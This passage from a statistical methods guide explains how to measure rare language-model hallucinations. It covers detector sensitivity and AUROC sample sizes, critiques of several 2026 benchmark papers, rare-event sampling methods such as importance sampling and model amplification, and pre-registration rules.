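| Claim | Hallucinations | Outputs at a 10% base rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of 80%, to within 10 points | 62 | 620 | 6,200 | 62,000 |
| Sensitivity of 80%, to within 5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 24,600 | 246,000 |
| AUROC of 0.8, to within 0.05 | 110 | 1,100 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| Better than chance, true AUROC 0.7 | 17 | 170 | 1,700 | 17,000 |
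| Better than chance, true AUROC 0.6 | 67 | 670 | 6,700 | 67,000 |
| Sensitivity of 80% against 70%, same outputs | 145 | 1,450 | 14,500 | 145,000 |
| AUROC of 0.80 against 0.75, same outputs | 238 | 2,380 | 23,800 | 238,000 |

### Twenty hallucinations in 1,161 peer reviews

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few detector tests at a realistic base rate in *HalluPeer*. They used a language model to plant errors in peer reviews of computer science papers, such as wrong numbers and results that the paper never reported. They trained detectors on the altered reviews, then tested them on real ones. Two experts checked 1,161 reviews from NeurIPS 2024 against the submitted papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 hallucinations, a base rate of 1.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute these errors to the reviewers, so they are not confirmed model output, but the same statistics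 apply.

The counts below are from the paper, and the intervals are exact 95% intervals calculated from them.

| Detector | Caught, of 20 | Interval for sensitivity | False alarms, of 1,141 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 62% to 97% | 3 (0.3%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 83% to 100% | 376 (33.0%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 | 75% to 99.9% | 337 (29.5%) |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 | 83% to 100% | 252 (22.1%) |
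| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 46% to 88% | 388 (34.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on planted errors | 16 | 56% to 94% | 264 (23.1%) |

In the main result, a detector trained only on planted errors caught every real one, but its true sensitivity could be as low as 83%. It caught 85% of planted errors in reviews from the same conference, which is within the interval of 83% to 100%, so the result doesn't show that real errors are easier to catch. The experts may also have overlooked some subtle errors, and if the detectors tend to miss the same ones, all the sensitivities in the table are too high.

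Lin and colleagues write that training "substantially" improved recall (sensitivity) over the untrained models. Qwen3-32B improved by a single review, from 19 to 20. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 14 to 16, and a difference of two can't produce a p-value below 0.5 in McNemar's test. The largest gap in the table, 20 against 14, is just significant, with a p-value of 0.031, but it would not be significant after correcting for the 15 possible comparisons between six detectors.

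The reduction in false alarms is much better supported. Training cut them from 337 to 252 for Qwen3-32B, and the p-value is below 0.001 however much the two sets of false alarms overlap. Lin and colleagues argue that a change of threshold can't explain the gain, because sensitivity rose while false alarms fell. But 20 hallucinations are too few to establish that sensitivity rose, or even that it held steady. If training had reduced the true sensitivity to 90%, the detector would still have had about a 12% chance of catching all 20.

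They also treat recall as the main measure of a detector's ability, although they estimate it less precisely than their other measures. Claude caught three fewer hallucinations than the trained Qwen3-32B (p = 0.25), but it raised 3 false alarms compared with Qwen3-32B's 252. An editor would have to read 20 flagged reviews with Claude and 272 with Qwen3-32B, so Claude looks like the better choice unless a missed error is very harmful.

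Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points would take about 3,600 reviews at this base rate, and estimating it to within 5 points would take about 14,300. Experts would have to compare each review with its paper.

In a separate check, Lin and colleagues ran the trained detector on 13,803 reviews and inspected 200 consecutive flags. They confirmed 11, or 5.5%, with an interval from about 3% to 10%. Some false alarms arose because a reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper itself. This check doesn't measure sensitivity, because it left out the reviews the detector didn't flag.

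### When sound outputs are scarce

Many benchmarks avoid a shortage of hallucinations by using questions that models often get wrong, but this can leave too few outputs without hallucinations. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on four small models, with 50 questions in each of three domains. Of the 200 answers in each domain, the models hallucinated in 93% for questions about common misconceptions, 74% for general knowledge questions and 2.5% for multiple-choice science questions.

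The domain with a 93% hallucination rate has only 14 sound answers, which limits the precision of the AUROC just as a shortage of hallucinations would. Cherif nonetheless describes the domain as having ample positive samples for robust discrimination. The best method there across all four models had an AUROC of 0.71, with a margin of error of about 0.12 by the Hanley–McNeil formula. The benchmark's highest score for a single model, 0.915, also comes from this domain, where each model gave only three or four sound answers on average.

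The domain with a 2.5% hallucination rate had five hallucinations. Self-consistency, which checks whether a model gives similar answers when asked repeatedly, had an AUROC of 0.932 there, with a bootstrap interval from 0.883 to 0.976. The Hanley–McNeil margin is about 0.15 on either side, three times as wide. The bootstrap interval is too narrow because resampling five hallucinations cannot produce one that scores lower than all five. If a sixth hallucination had scored in the middle of the sound answers, the AUROC would have been (5 × 0.932 + 0.5)/6 = 0.86, below the bottom of the bootstrap interval.

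All five hallucinations also came from the same model. The other three models gave only sound answers in this domain, so AUROC is undefined for them. This is why 18 of the 72 combinations of method, model and domain have no score. For the model that hallucinated, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.778, with a margin of about 0.25. Part of the 0.932 therefore seems to come from telling that model's answers apart from the other models' answers. Cherif advises caution about the 0.932 because it is based on five cases, but still recommends self-consistency for domains where hallucinations are rare.

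### Checking a high score

A detector can also have a high AUROC on hundreds of hallucinations without detecting anything useful. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains the answer text, so a method can succeed by picking up differences in wording. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a language model. The paper's own detector, DRIFT, which reads a model's internal activations, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

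Hussain and Kantarcioglu applied three checks to scores above 0.85:

- The lower end of a bootstrap 95% interval must be above 0.80.
- The average score after randomly shuffling the labels should be close to 0.5.
- The score must beat the word-frequency baseline by more than 0.05.

Of the eight high scores they list, three passed, all on HaluBench, a dataset of question answering with 250 hallucinated and 250 sound answers.

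The checks would be less reliable with few hallucinations. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, an AUROC of 0.915 passes the first check with 11 hallucinations, while one of 0.86 needs about 60. A perfect score passes with any number of hallucinations, because every resample is also perfect. One method in *PARALLAX* has a bootstrap interval from 1.00 to 1.00, which three hallucinations could also have produced.

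The average of the shuffled scores is close to 0.5 however small the sample, so their spread is more informative. With ten hallucinations and many sound outputs, about one shuffle in 40 would score above 0.68 by chance. The third check also depends on sample size. Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose a lead of 0.05 because it was larger than the typical margin of error in their experiments, 0.024. With 20 hallucinations and an AUROC of 0.8, the margin is 0.12, so a lead of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

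Even the results that passed may be less precise than reported. The paper describes reserving 20% of each dataset for testing, which would leave 50 hallucinated and 50 sound answers in HaluBench. With that many answers, DRIFT's score of 0.915 should have a margin of about 0.06. The published margin is about 0.025, which is what all 500 answers would give. The lower end of the range would be above 0.80 with either margin.

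Some of the paper's figures also conflict. According to the text, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on the RAGTruth dataset, but the main results include scores of 0.39 and 0.78. DRIFT's score on the medical dataset MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in the list of checked scores. The HaluEval experiment is strong evidence that wording can inflate a score, but the rankings on RAGTruth and MedHallu need confirmation.

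### How the mix of hallucinations changes AUROC

A detector's AUROC also depends on which kinds of hallucination the sample contains. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) asked four models each factual question three times and counted a question as hallucinated if all three answers were wrong. A detector based on disagreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 when a model's wrong answers varied, but only 0.34 to 0.55 when the model mostly repeated one wrong answer.

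Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is partly circular, since agreement between answers both defines the groups and determines the detector's score. They tried two other measures, based on the wording and meaning of the full responses. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, but varying errors were still easier to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. In a stricter test on one model, they used some answers to define the groups and different ones to score the detector. The gap remained on two datasets and nearly disappeared on the third, but this test used only 50 questions per dataset.

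The overall AUROC is the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by their shares of the hallucinations. On the TriviaQA dataset, 77.4% of the hallucinations from a model called LLaDA were repeated errors, compared with 30.3% for a model called Dream. The overall figures follow from the published ones for each group:

LLaDA: 0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 ≈ 0.61

Dream: 0.303 × 0.511 + 0.697 × 0.881 ≈ 0.77

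The detector's overall AUROC is much higher on Dream than on LLaDA entirely because the two models repeated their errors at different rates. If Dream had repeated its errors as often as LLaDA did, the detector's overall AUROC on Dream would have been 0.59.

Across models and datasets, repeated errors made up between 16% and 77% of hallucinations, so an AUROC measured on one model is a poor guide to another. The share also depends on the rule for deciding whether two answers match. Under a stricter rule, the share for LLaDA on the PopQA dataset fell from 65% to 20%.

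In a small study, the mix of hallucination types also varies by chance. Suppose half of a model's hallucinations are repeated errors, which a detector catches with an AUROC of 0.5, and half are varying errors, with an AUROC of 0.9. The true overall AUROC is 0.7. A sample of 20 hallucinations could easily contain anywhere from 6 to 14 repeated errors, and that difference alone would move the expected AUROC from 0.78 to 0.62. A researcher who wants separate results for each type needs a full-sized sample of each. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 points for both types takes 62 hallucinations of each type.

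### The 100-event and ten-event rules

Medical statisticians, who call rare outcomes events, have two rules of thumb: testing an existing prediction model takes at least 100 events, and fitting a new one takes at least ten events for each parameter.

The 100-event rule comes from a 2005 study by Vergouwe and colleagues of a model that predicted whether tissue left after treatment for testicular cancer was benign. They calculated that detecting a fall in AUROC from 0.83 to 0.73 in new patients with 80% power would take 81 to 106 events, depending on the scenario. They suggested a minimum of 100 events and 100 non-events, and warned that some questions would need many more.

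This rule carries over fairly well to hallucination detectors because it concerns the same statistic. With 100 hallucinations, an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of about 0.05 and a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of about 8 points, which is precise enough for many decisions. But 100 is far more than needed to show that a good detector beats chance, and less than half the 238 needed to separate AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 in the example above. The rule also requires 100 non-events, and the *HalluScan* domain with 186 hallucinations has only 14 sound answers.

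The ten-event rule is best known from simulations that Peduzzi and colleagues published in 1996. They started with a heart disease trial in which 252 of 673 patients died, and fitted logistic regressions with seven predictors to simulated samples with fewer deaths. With fewer than ten deaths per predictor, the coefficients became biased and their confidence intervals unreliable. In 2016, van Smeden and colleagues called the evidence for the rule weak. They found that the results of such simulations depended heavily on how researchers handled samples in which the predictors perfectly separated the two outcomes.

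The ten-event rule makes little sense for most modern detectors. DRIFT uses 49,164 features when it is applied to the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, so the rule would require nearly half a million hallucinations, while HaluBench has 250. With so many features, an ordinary logistic regression could fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. DRIFT uses a penalised regression, which shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting, and it should be judged by its performance on outputs that it wasn't trained on.

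The rule is still a reasonable starting point for combining a few warning signs in an ordinary regression. Under it, the 20 hallucinations in *HalluPeer* would support only two parameters, and using them all to fit the model would leave none for testing. When genuine hallucinations are that scarce, it is better to train the detector on other data, as Lin and colleagues did with planted errors, and keep all the genuine ones for the test.

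## Sampling methods that yield more episodes

At a base rate of 1%, a random sample needs about 6,200 outputs to produce the 62 hallucinations required to measure a detector's sensitivity to within 10 points. Other sampling methods can guarantee a set number of hallucinations or find them with less checking, but each relies on an assumption that simple random sampling doesn't need. Figures below without a named source are calculations, often based on invented rates.

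### Sampling until a fixed number of failures

The simplest change is to fix the number of failures instead of the number of prompts. The researcher chooses a target r, draws prompts at random, checks the answers in order and stops at the r-th failure. If that takes n answers, the estimated failure rate is

(r − 1) / (n − 1)

A study that samples answers until it reaches a target of r failures can estimate the failure rate as (r − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the total number of answers. *On a method of estimating frequencies* (Haldane, 1945) proved that this estimate, which leaves out the last answer, is unbiased. The more obvious estimate, r/n, is too high on average because the last answer is always a failure. It averages about double the true rate with a target of two failures, and is about 5% too high with a target of 20.

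The National Academies' *Data and Management Strategies for Recreational Fisheries with Annual Catch Limits* (2021) applies the method to rare species of fish. If the 20th rare fish is the 10,000th fish caught, the estimated rate is 19/9,999, or 0.19%. Whatever the true rate, the relative standard error is at most about √r/(r − 1), where r is the number of failures at which sampling stops. This limit is 23.5% for 20 failures and 10.1% for 100.

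*Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) explains that no fixed sample size can guarantee a given relative accuracy for every possible rate. Sampling until a set number of failures occurs can provide that guarantee, but the workload is unpredictable. At a failure rate of 1%, reaching 20 failures takes 2,000 answers on average, though about 1,200 to 3,000 would be unsurprising. At 0.1%, it takes ten times as many. If the model never fails, the study never ends, so the researcher also needs a cap on the number of answers.

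This approach suits detector studies because a researcher who stops at 62 hallucinations knows roughly how precise the sensitivity estimate will be. The usual formula for sensitivity still applies, because the decision to stop doesn't depend on the detector's scores.

The method assumes that answers are independent and come in random order. Clustering can violate this assumption, as in the National Academies' example, where one fishing trip may land many rare fish and another none. A researcher who repeats prompts should therefore count the prompts that produced a failure rather than the failed answers. The labels also have to be final, so if a second checker rejects two of the 20 failures, sampling has to resume until 20 are confirmed.

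### Oversampling risky prompts

Unlike stopping at a fixed count, testing more of the prompts that are likely to cause failures reduces the number of answers the researcher must check per failure. The researcher divides the prompts into groups, called strata, before seeing any answers, and finds each group's share of the target population. The researcher then samples heavily from the risky group, measures each group's failure rate separately, and averages the rates, weighted by population share.

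Suppose 20% of the questions put to a legal assistant ask for case citations. The model hallucinates on 4% of these and on 0.25% of the rest, so its overall rate is

0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 1%

The table compares three ways to divide 4,000 prompts between the groups.

| Citation questions | Other questions | Expected failures | 95% margin on the 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (as in a random sample) | 3,200 | 32 + 8 = 40 | ±0.31 points |
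| 2,000 | 2,000 | 80 + 5 = 85 | ±0.25 points |
| 3,600 | 400 | 144 + 1 = 145 | ±0.41 points |

Splitting the prompts equally between citation questions and other questions more than doubles the number of failures, and a random sample would need about 6,300 prompts to be as precise. But in a weighted sample, more failures do not always mean a more precise estimate. Testing 3,600 citation questions produces the most failures but the least precise estimate, because the 400 other questions represent 80% of the population and each failure among them adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimated rate.

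The estimate also depends on the researcher knowing the population shares. If citation questions make up 30% of use, the true rate is about 1.4%, and testing more prompts would not reveal the mistake.

Estimating a detector's sensitivity requires the same weights. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hallucinations on citation questions and 50% on the others. Citation questions account for 80% of all hallucinations, so its true sensitivity is 82%. In the equal split, they account for 80 of the 85 hallucinations, so an unweighted calculation would give 88%.

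### Sampling by risk score

Importance sampling extends this idea from groups to individual prompts or outputs. The researcher chooses each one's probability of selection, then weights each failure by its share of the target population divided by its share of the sampling distribution. In the equal split above, citation questions make up 20% of the population and 50% of the sample, so each failure on them counts as 20/50, or 0.4. Each failure on other questions counts as 80/50, or 1.6. The estimate is (80 × 0.4 + 5 × 1.6) / 4,000, which is again 1%. It is correct on average as long as every possible failure has some chance of selection.

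Pinterest has used this method daily for over a year, according to Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They estimate the share of views that go to posts breaking a given policy, which is a different problem from hallucination but has the same statistics. Their system samples each post in proportion to

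C × (s + ε)

where C is the number of views, s is a risk score from an existing safety model, and ε is a small constant that gives even low-scoring posts a chance of selection. A language model labels the sampled posts, and reweighting then removes the effect of the risk score. The score decides which posts get a label but never serves as one.

In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high as when sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't work out how many violations the samples contained. Dobi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 0.5% of posts broke the rules. Using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%, a gain that would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many labels.

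More aggressive weighting made the estimate less precise. When the researchers raised the risk score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score because a few posts with very large weights dominated the result. They recommend the mildest weighting that produces enough violations. Making the risk score much less accurate widened the interval by only 63% and left the estimate unbiased.

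Better sampling doesn't correct labelling errors, so Dobi and colleagues monitor these errors by sending a random part of each sample to human checkers. They normally publish the uncorrected rate, but apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

For hallucinations, the risk score could come from a judge or from a measure of the model's uncertainty. The simplest version of this method is to check every flagged output and a random sample of the rest. If researchers then use the sample to test a detector that resembles the risk score, the hallucinations that the detector misses will be scarce in the sample and have large weights. The detector's estimated sensitivity may therefore depend on only one or two of them.

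### The cross-entropy method

A researcher without a risk score can use the first failures to learn which prompts are risky. Kim and colleagues did this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, using nine templates for school mathematics problems. They made about 100,000 versions of each template by changing the names and numbers. Three small models answered every problem several times, and a problem counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong.

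The failures were concentrated on a few values. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7, one of 31 possible values. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math's failures occurred when the water term of the ratio was 1, because the model tended to convert cups into teaspoons needlessly.

The cross-entropy method finds such values automatically:

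1. Give every value of every parameter (each name, number or fraction) an equal probability.
2. Draw a batch of problems and record the failures.
3. For each parameter, calculate the share of failures that had each value, weighting the failures to correct for how the batch was drawn.
4. Move the probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares. If there were no failures, leave them unchanged.
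5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten rounds in total.
6. Mix the result with the original distribution, which gets a share of 10% to 50%. With a 10% share, no failure can have a weight above ten.
7. Estimate the failure rate by importance sampling from this mixture.

The method needed up to 156 times fewer problems than uniform sampling for an interval of the same width. That figure comes from a single case, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit, with 16 answers per vote. The published concentration figures imply that nearly all the failures in that case came from one multiplication, 35 × 43, which appears in about one in 540 versions of the problem. On the same problem, the reduction was 2.75-fold with eight answers per vote and 1.06-fold with four. Across all 52 results with a 10% share for the original distribution, the next largest reduction was 17-fold and the median was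 just under threefold.

A simple calculation shows why most savings are modest. Suppose a group makes up a share W of the inputs and a share F of the failures, and failures are still rare within it. Dividing the sample optimally between this group and everything else reduces the required size by a factor of

1 / [√(W × F) + √((1 − W)(1 − F))]²

For the fraction 2/7, 1/31 of the inputs (W) contain 82% of the failures (F), so the factor is only about three. The researcher still has to search the other 97% of inputs for the remaining 18% of failures. Kim and colleagues saved a factor of 4.5 to 5.4 on this template, with 24 answers per vote, by adjusting every parameter at once.

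The method also needs some failures to start from. At a failure rate of 0.01%, a first batch of 1,000 problems has about a 10% chance of containing one. Kim and colleagues left out nine of their 27 combinations of model and template because they found no failures in about 100,000 problems. The reported savings therefore come from cases where ordinary sampling had already found failures. The lowest rate they measured was 0.017%, which is 17 times the 0.001% failure rate meant by "five nines". They also simulated repeated sampling by drawing from a stored set of 16 to 40 answers per problem, so the savings have not been tested with newly generated answers.

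### Whether open-ended hallucinations are concentrated enough

To use this method on hallucinations, a researcher would have to describe prompts by features such as topic, obscurity and whether they ask for a citation. The researcher would also need to know how common each combination of features is in real use, because the weights depend on it. Kim and colleagues knew the exact distribution for the arithmetic templates because they created it.

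Hallucinations would also have to cluster on those features, and there is some evidence that they do. Models in *HalluHard* tended to guess about obscure items, and hallucination rates differed widely between the domains that Cherif tested. But this method adjusts each feature separately, so it would work less well if hallucinations required a particular combination, such as an obscure topic and a request for a page number.

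The arithmetic failures were also unusually consistent, because majority voting removes occasional mistakes. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective for single answers, which are what most users see. Some models in *The Detectability Gap* repeated their errors far more often than others, so the method's benefit would probably vary greatly between models.

Checking the answers would be the largest expense. Kim and colleagues could use batches of 500 to 100,000 in every round because a formula gives the right answer to each arithmetic problem. If a person has to compare each answer with its sources, ten rounds at the smallest batch size would take 5,000 checks. A random sample of 5,000 answers would already contain about 50 failures at a failure rate of 1%.

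### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

When a model rarely fails on any prompt, the researcher can temporarily change the model instead. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. The researcher then weights each answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 answers, this method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) mentions using extreme value theory to extrapolate from small evaluations, but this alternative depends on fragile estimates of the shape of the distribution's tail (see the section on pre-registration).

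*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the difference between a model before and after training that made a failure rarer. In the paper's main example, Qwen3-8B writes code to compare two secret tokens. The model fails if it uses an ordinary comparison, whose running time can reveal information about the secret.

**Amplify.** Let p_M be the probability that the earlier model gives to the next token, and p_N the probability after the extra training. The method samples from a new distribution,

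log p_α = log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) − log Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Higher values reverse the effect of the training further, which should make the failure more common.

**Locate.** The researcher generates a small batch of outputs, usually 128, at each of several values of α. Without labelling the outputs, the researcher measures how far the model's distribution has moved from the earlier model's at each value. The researcher uses these measurements to estimate α*, the value at which failures have become common but have not yet levelled off.

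**Estimate.** The researcher labels 1,024 new outputs at α* and calculates their failure rate, P*. The token probabilities of the failures also show how quickly their log probability rises with α. The average of these slopes, s, gives the failure rate at any lower value of α, if the log of the failure rate follows a straight line:

P(α) = P* × e^(−(α* − α)s)

In the main example, α* was 4.5 and 124 of the 1,024 outputs failed, a rate of 12.1%. The trained model is 5.5 steps away. If the slope were 1.5 (an invented value), the trained model's failure rate would be 12.1% × e^(−8.25), or about 0.0032%. With a slope of 1.4, it would be 0.0055%. A 7% error in the slope changes the estimated failure rate by a factor of 1.7.

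Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three of the counts. The typical error was a factor of about 1.4, at failure rates down to a few in 100,000. By contrast, when they used ordinary sampling with 1,024 labels for each of 49 failure rates, they found no failures for 30 of them.

The method's worst underestimate was for a program that loads data from a file. It estimated about one failure in 100,000 outputs, but the direct count found eight. Only one of the eight failing programs also appeared among the amplified model's failures. All eight used a safe loading function but failed the test because they mishandled an error, so they didn't show the vulnerability the test was meant to find. In another task, the estimate was five times too high.

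Reweighting the same outputs by importance sampling was more accurate when the amplified model produced nearly all the kinds of failure found in the direct count. When it didn't, the reweighted estimates could be far off, with one about 75 times too low and another 11 times too high.

The agreement with direct counts is also less exact than it looks. Some of those counts contain only five failures, and the exact 95% interval for a count of five spans a factor of seven. The 41 comparisons exclude cases with fewer than five failures. They also exclude a task on which the method would have overestimated two failure rates by factors of 10.8 and 71. Reichherzer and colleagues excluded this task under a rule that the method gives no estimate when more than half of the amplified outputs fail, but they added the rule after collecting the task's direct counts.

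The tests used one small model writing short pieces of code for fixed prompts. To apply the method to hallucinations, a researcher would need the full token probabilities of two versions of a model, one of them trained to hallucinate less. That rules out most outside studies of commercial models. Hallucinations also take many more forms than an unsafe line of code. An amplified model might invent hundreds of court cases but none that the original model would invent, and reweighting failed in that situation.

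### Planted hallucinations

Hallucinations from an amplified model are not fully natural. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish natural errors from semi-natural errors, which a model makes under conditions chosen to provoke them, and synthetic errors, which researchers create directly. For example, withholding a document that the model needs to answer a question produces semi-natural errors, while planted hallucinations are synthetic.

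A researcher can plant hallucinations by inserting errors into correct outputs, either by hand or with another model, and recording what changed. The detector then scores both the altered and the original outputs. This supplies as many hallucinations as the researcher wants, with known labels. But the detector's sensitivity to planted errors applies to natural ones only if it catches both equally often.

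The evidence on that assumption is mixed. Lin and colleagues trained a detector on planted errors, and it caught all 20 natural ones. They also tested their detectors on errors planted by two other models, and the F1 scores for deciding whether a review contained an error changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. This suggests that the detectors hadn't simply learned one model's style, but all of the errors in this test were planted.

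A detector can also do well on real examples for the wrong reason. In *Lost in Speech* (2026), researchers tested two classifiers trained only on synthetic errors. Both did at least as well on real articles, where people had written the false ones. The researchers then had a language model rewrite 290 truthful Russian articles without changing any facts. One classifier, which had flagged 35% of truthful articles before, flagged every rewritten one. The other flagged 59% of the rewritten articles and 89% of the synthetic hallucinations. The first classifier was largely detecting machine-written text, which would make it useless in a hallucination study, where every output is machine-written.

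Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a similar problem. Differences in wording explained 81% of the variation in detectors' AUROCs in the four datasets with answers in the prompt, but only 8% in the two where models wrote their own answers.

Testing the assumption requires natural hallucinations. Suppose a detector catches 90% of planted errors, measured very precisely, but only 80% of natural ones. The number of natural hallucinations needed for an 80% chance of detecting this gap is about

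k = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.1² ≈ 85

It takes only 62 natural hallucinations to measure sensitivity to them directly, to within 10 points. A researcher with enough natural hallucinations to check the planted ones therefore does not need the planted ones to estimate sensitivity. Planted hallucinations are more useful for training a detector or for finding out how many errors the human checkers miss.

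## What to fix in a pre-registration when the event count is unknown

A researcher chooses how many prompts to run, but the number of genuine hallucinations they produce depends on chance and the unknown base rate. Sampling until a set number of hallucinations occur fixes the count, but the number of prompts needed is then unknown. Either way, the researcher should decide before collecting data what to conclude if too few hallucinations turn up, because it is tempting to relax the criteria after seeing the results. Figures below without a named source are calculations.

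### Planning for a random number of failures

Suppose a pilot finds three failures in 300 prompts, an estimated rate of 1%, and the main study needs 20 failures. Running 2,000 prompts would produce 20 on average, but even if the true rate is exactly 1%, 47% of such studies would produce fewer than 20. At that rate, a 90% chance of at least 20 failures requires about 2,590 prompts.

Uncertainty about the rate is a bigger problem. The pilot is compatible with any rate from 0.2% to 2.9%.

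| True rate | Chance of at least 20 failures in 2,590 prompts | Prompts needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | almost none | 12,950 |
| 0.5% | 4% | 5,180 |
| 1% | 90% | 2,590 |
| 2.9% | over 99% | 890 |

If the true rate is half the pilot's estimate, the chance of reaching 20 failures falls from 90% to about 4%. Averaged over the rates that remain plausible after the pilot, the chance is about 79% with a uniform prior and 70% with the Jeffreys prior.

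Planning for a rate near the low end of the pilot's range is safer. Three failures in 300 prompts give about 80% confidence that the rate is at least 0.5%, so the researcher could budget for 5,180 prompts and stop sooner if failures come faster. The researcher should also decide whether the pilot's failures count towards the 20. If the main study went ahead only because the pilot found failures, including them would push the estimated rate up.

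### What to write down

The table lists what to fix in advance, with an example that compares how often two legal assistants invent court cases.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Assistant B invents court cases less often than assistant A. |
| Unit | One response. Each assistant answers each prompt once. |
| Labelling | A program looks up every cited case. Two people who don't know which assistant wrote the answer check each case that the program can't find. |
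| Smallest effect of interest | A twofold difference, such as 1% against 0.5%. |
| Minimum number of genuine episodes | 72 confirmed failures across both assistants. |
| Stopping rule | Check answers in random order, the same number from each assistant, until 72 failures are confirmed or each assistant has answered 5,540 prompts. |
| Verdict if the minimum is missed | No estimate of the ratio and no claim that the assistants are equally good. Publish the counts and the interval. |

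The minimum of 72 events across both assistants gives the exact test 80% power, as calculated earlier. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 5,540 prompts per assistant give a 90% chance of reaching that minimum. The smallest effect of interest should be the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as which assistant a law firm buys. A pilot study's estimate of the difference is a poor substitute because it may be inflated.

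A minimum number of failures helps guard against overstating a difference or misreading a null result, but it isn't needed to control false positives. Suppose the study reaches 5,540 prompts with only 12 failures, 11 of them from assistant A. The p-value is 0.006, which is valid because the decision to stop didn't depend on which assistant had failed. The researcher could reasonably conclude that A is worse, if the plan allowed that claim below the minimum. But the observed ratio of 11 to one probably overstates the true difference. With only 12 failures, the study also had little chance of detecting a real difference, so a split of seven to five would not have shown that the assistants are equally good.

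Each claim needs its own minimum number of failures, and it helps to register a fallback claim that a low count would support. If 2,590 prompts produce five failures instead of 20, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.06% to 0.45%. Five failures are too few to test a detector, but enough to show that the rate is below 1%.

### Adding prompts after seeing the result

Running more prompts and testing again when a result just misses significance raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose two models are equally likely to fail, and a researcher runs the exact test after every failure from the sixth to the twentieth, stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05. The chance of wrongly finding a difference is 10.7%, compared with 4.1% for a single test at 20 failures. With no limit on the number of failures, this chance approaches 100%.

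Whether adding prompts raises the false-positive rate depends on what information the researcher uses to decide whether to continue. In a comparison between models, the total number of failures doesn't show which model is worse, so a researcher who sees only the total can keep adding prompts without raising the false-positive rate. A colleague can keep each model's count hidden until the end. This doesn't work for a claim that a failure rate is below a limit, because the total is the result being tested.

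Sequential designs let the researcher check the results early but require stronger evidence to stop then. O'Brien and Fleming published a widely used design in 1979 that sets a very strict criterion for the first look and leaves the final criterion almost unchanged. In the example above, the researcher could look once at 36 failures and stop if the split is at least 27 to nine, which has a p-value of 0.004. Otherwise the study continues to 72 failures, where a split of 45 to 27 is significant. The overall false-positive rate stays below 5%. If one assistant's true failure rate is twice the other's, the study has about a 19% chance of stopping at the first look.

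For a rate claim, the researcher can test the results after every answer with the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. In the earlier example of a company with a 1% release limit, the researcher tracks the ratio of the results' likelihood at a true rate of 0.5% to their likelihood at 1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each sound answer multiplies it by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and each failure multiplies it by 0.005/0.01, which halves it. The model passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 0.2.

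A model with no failures passes after 595 answers, and each failure adds about 139 to that number. A model with three failures in its first 96 answers fails. A model with a true failure rate at the 1% limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, and one at 0.5% has at most a 20% chance of failing, however long the test runs. The test takes roughly 1,500 answers on average at a true rate of 0.5% and 850 at 1%, while the fixed plan with similar error rates takes 1,941. Some runs will take longer than the fixed plan, so the company needs to reserve a larger budget. The measured failure rate is also biased, because models tend to pass early when they have few failures by chance.

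### A protocol with five gates

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Luca Zhou, June 2026) presents a protocol that includes a minimum number of extreme cases. The protocol is for toxicity scores, but studies of rare hallucinations have the same problem of drawing conclusions from a small part of the data.

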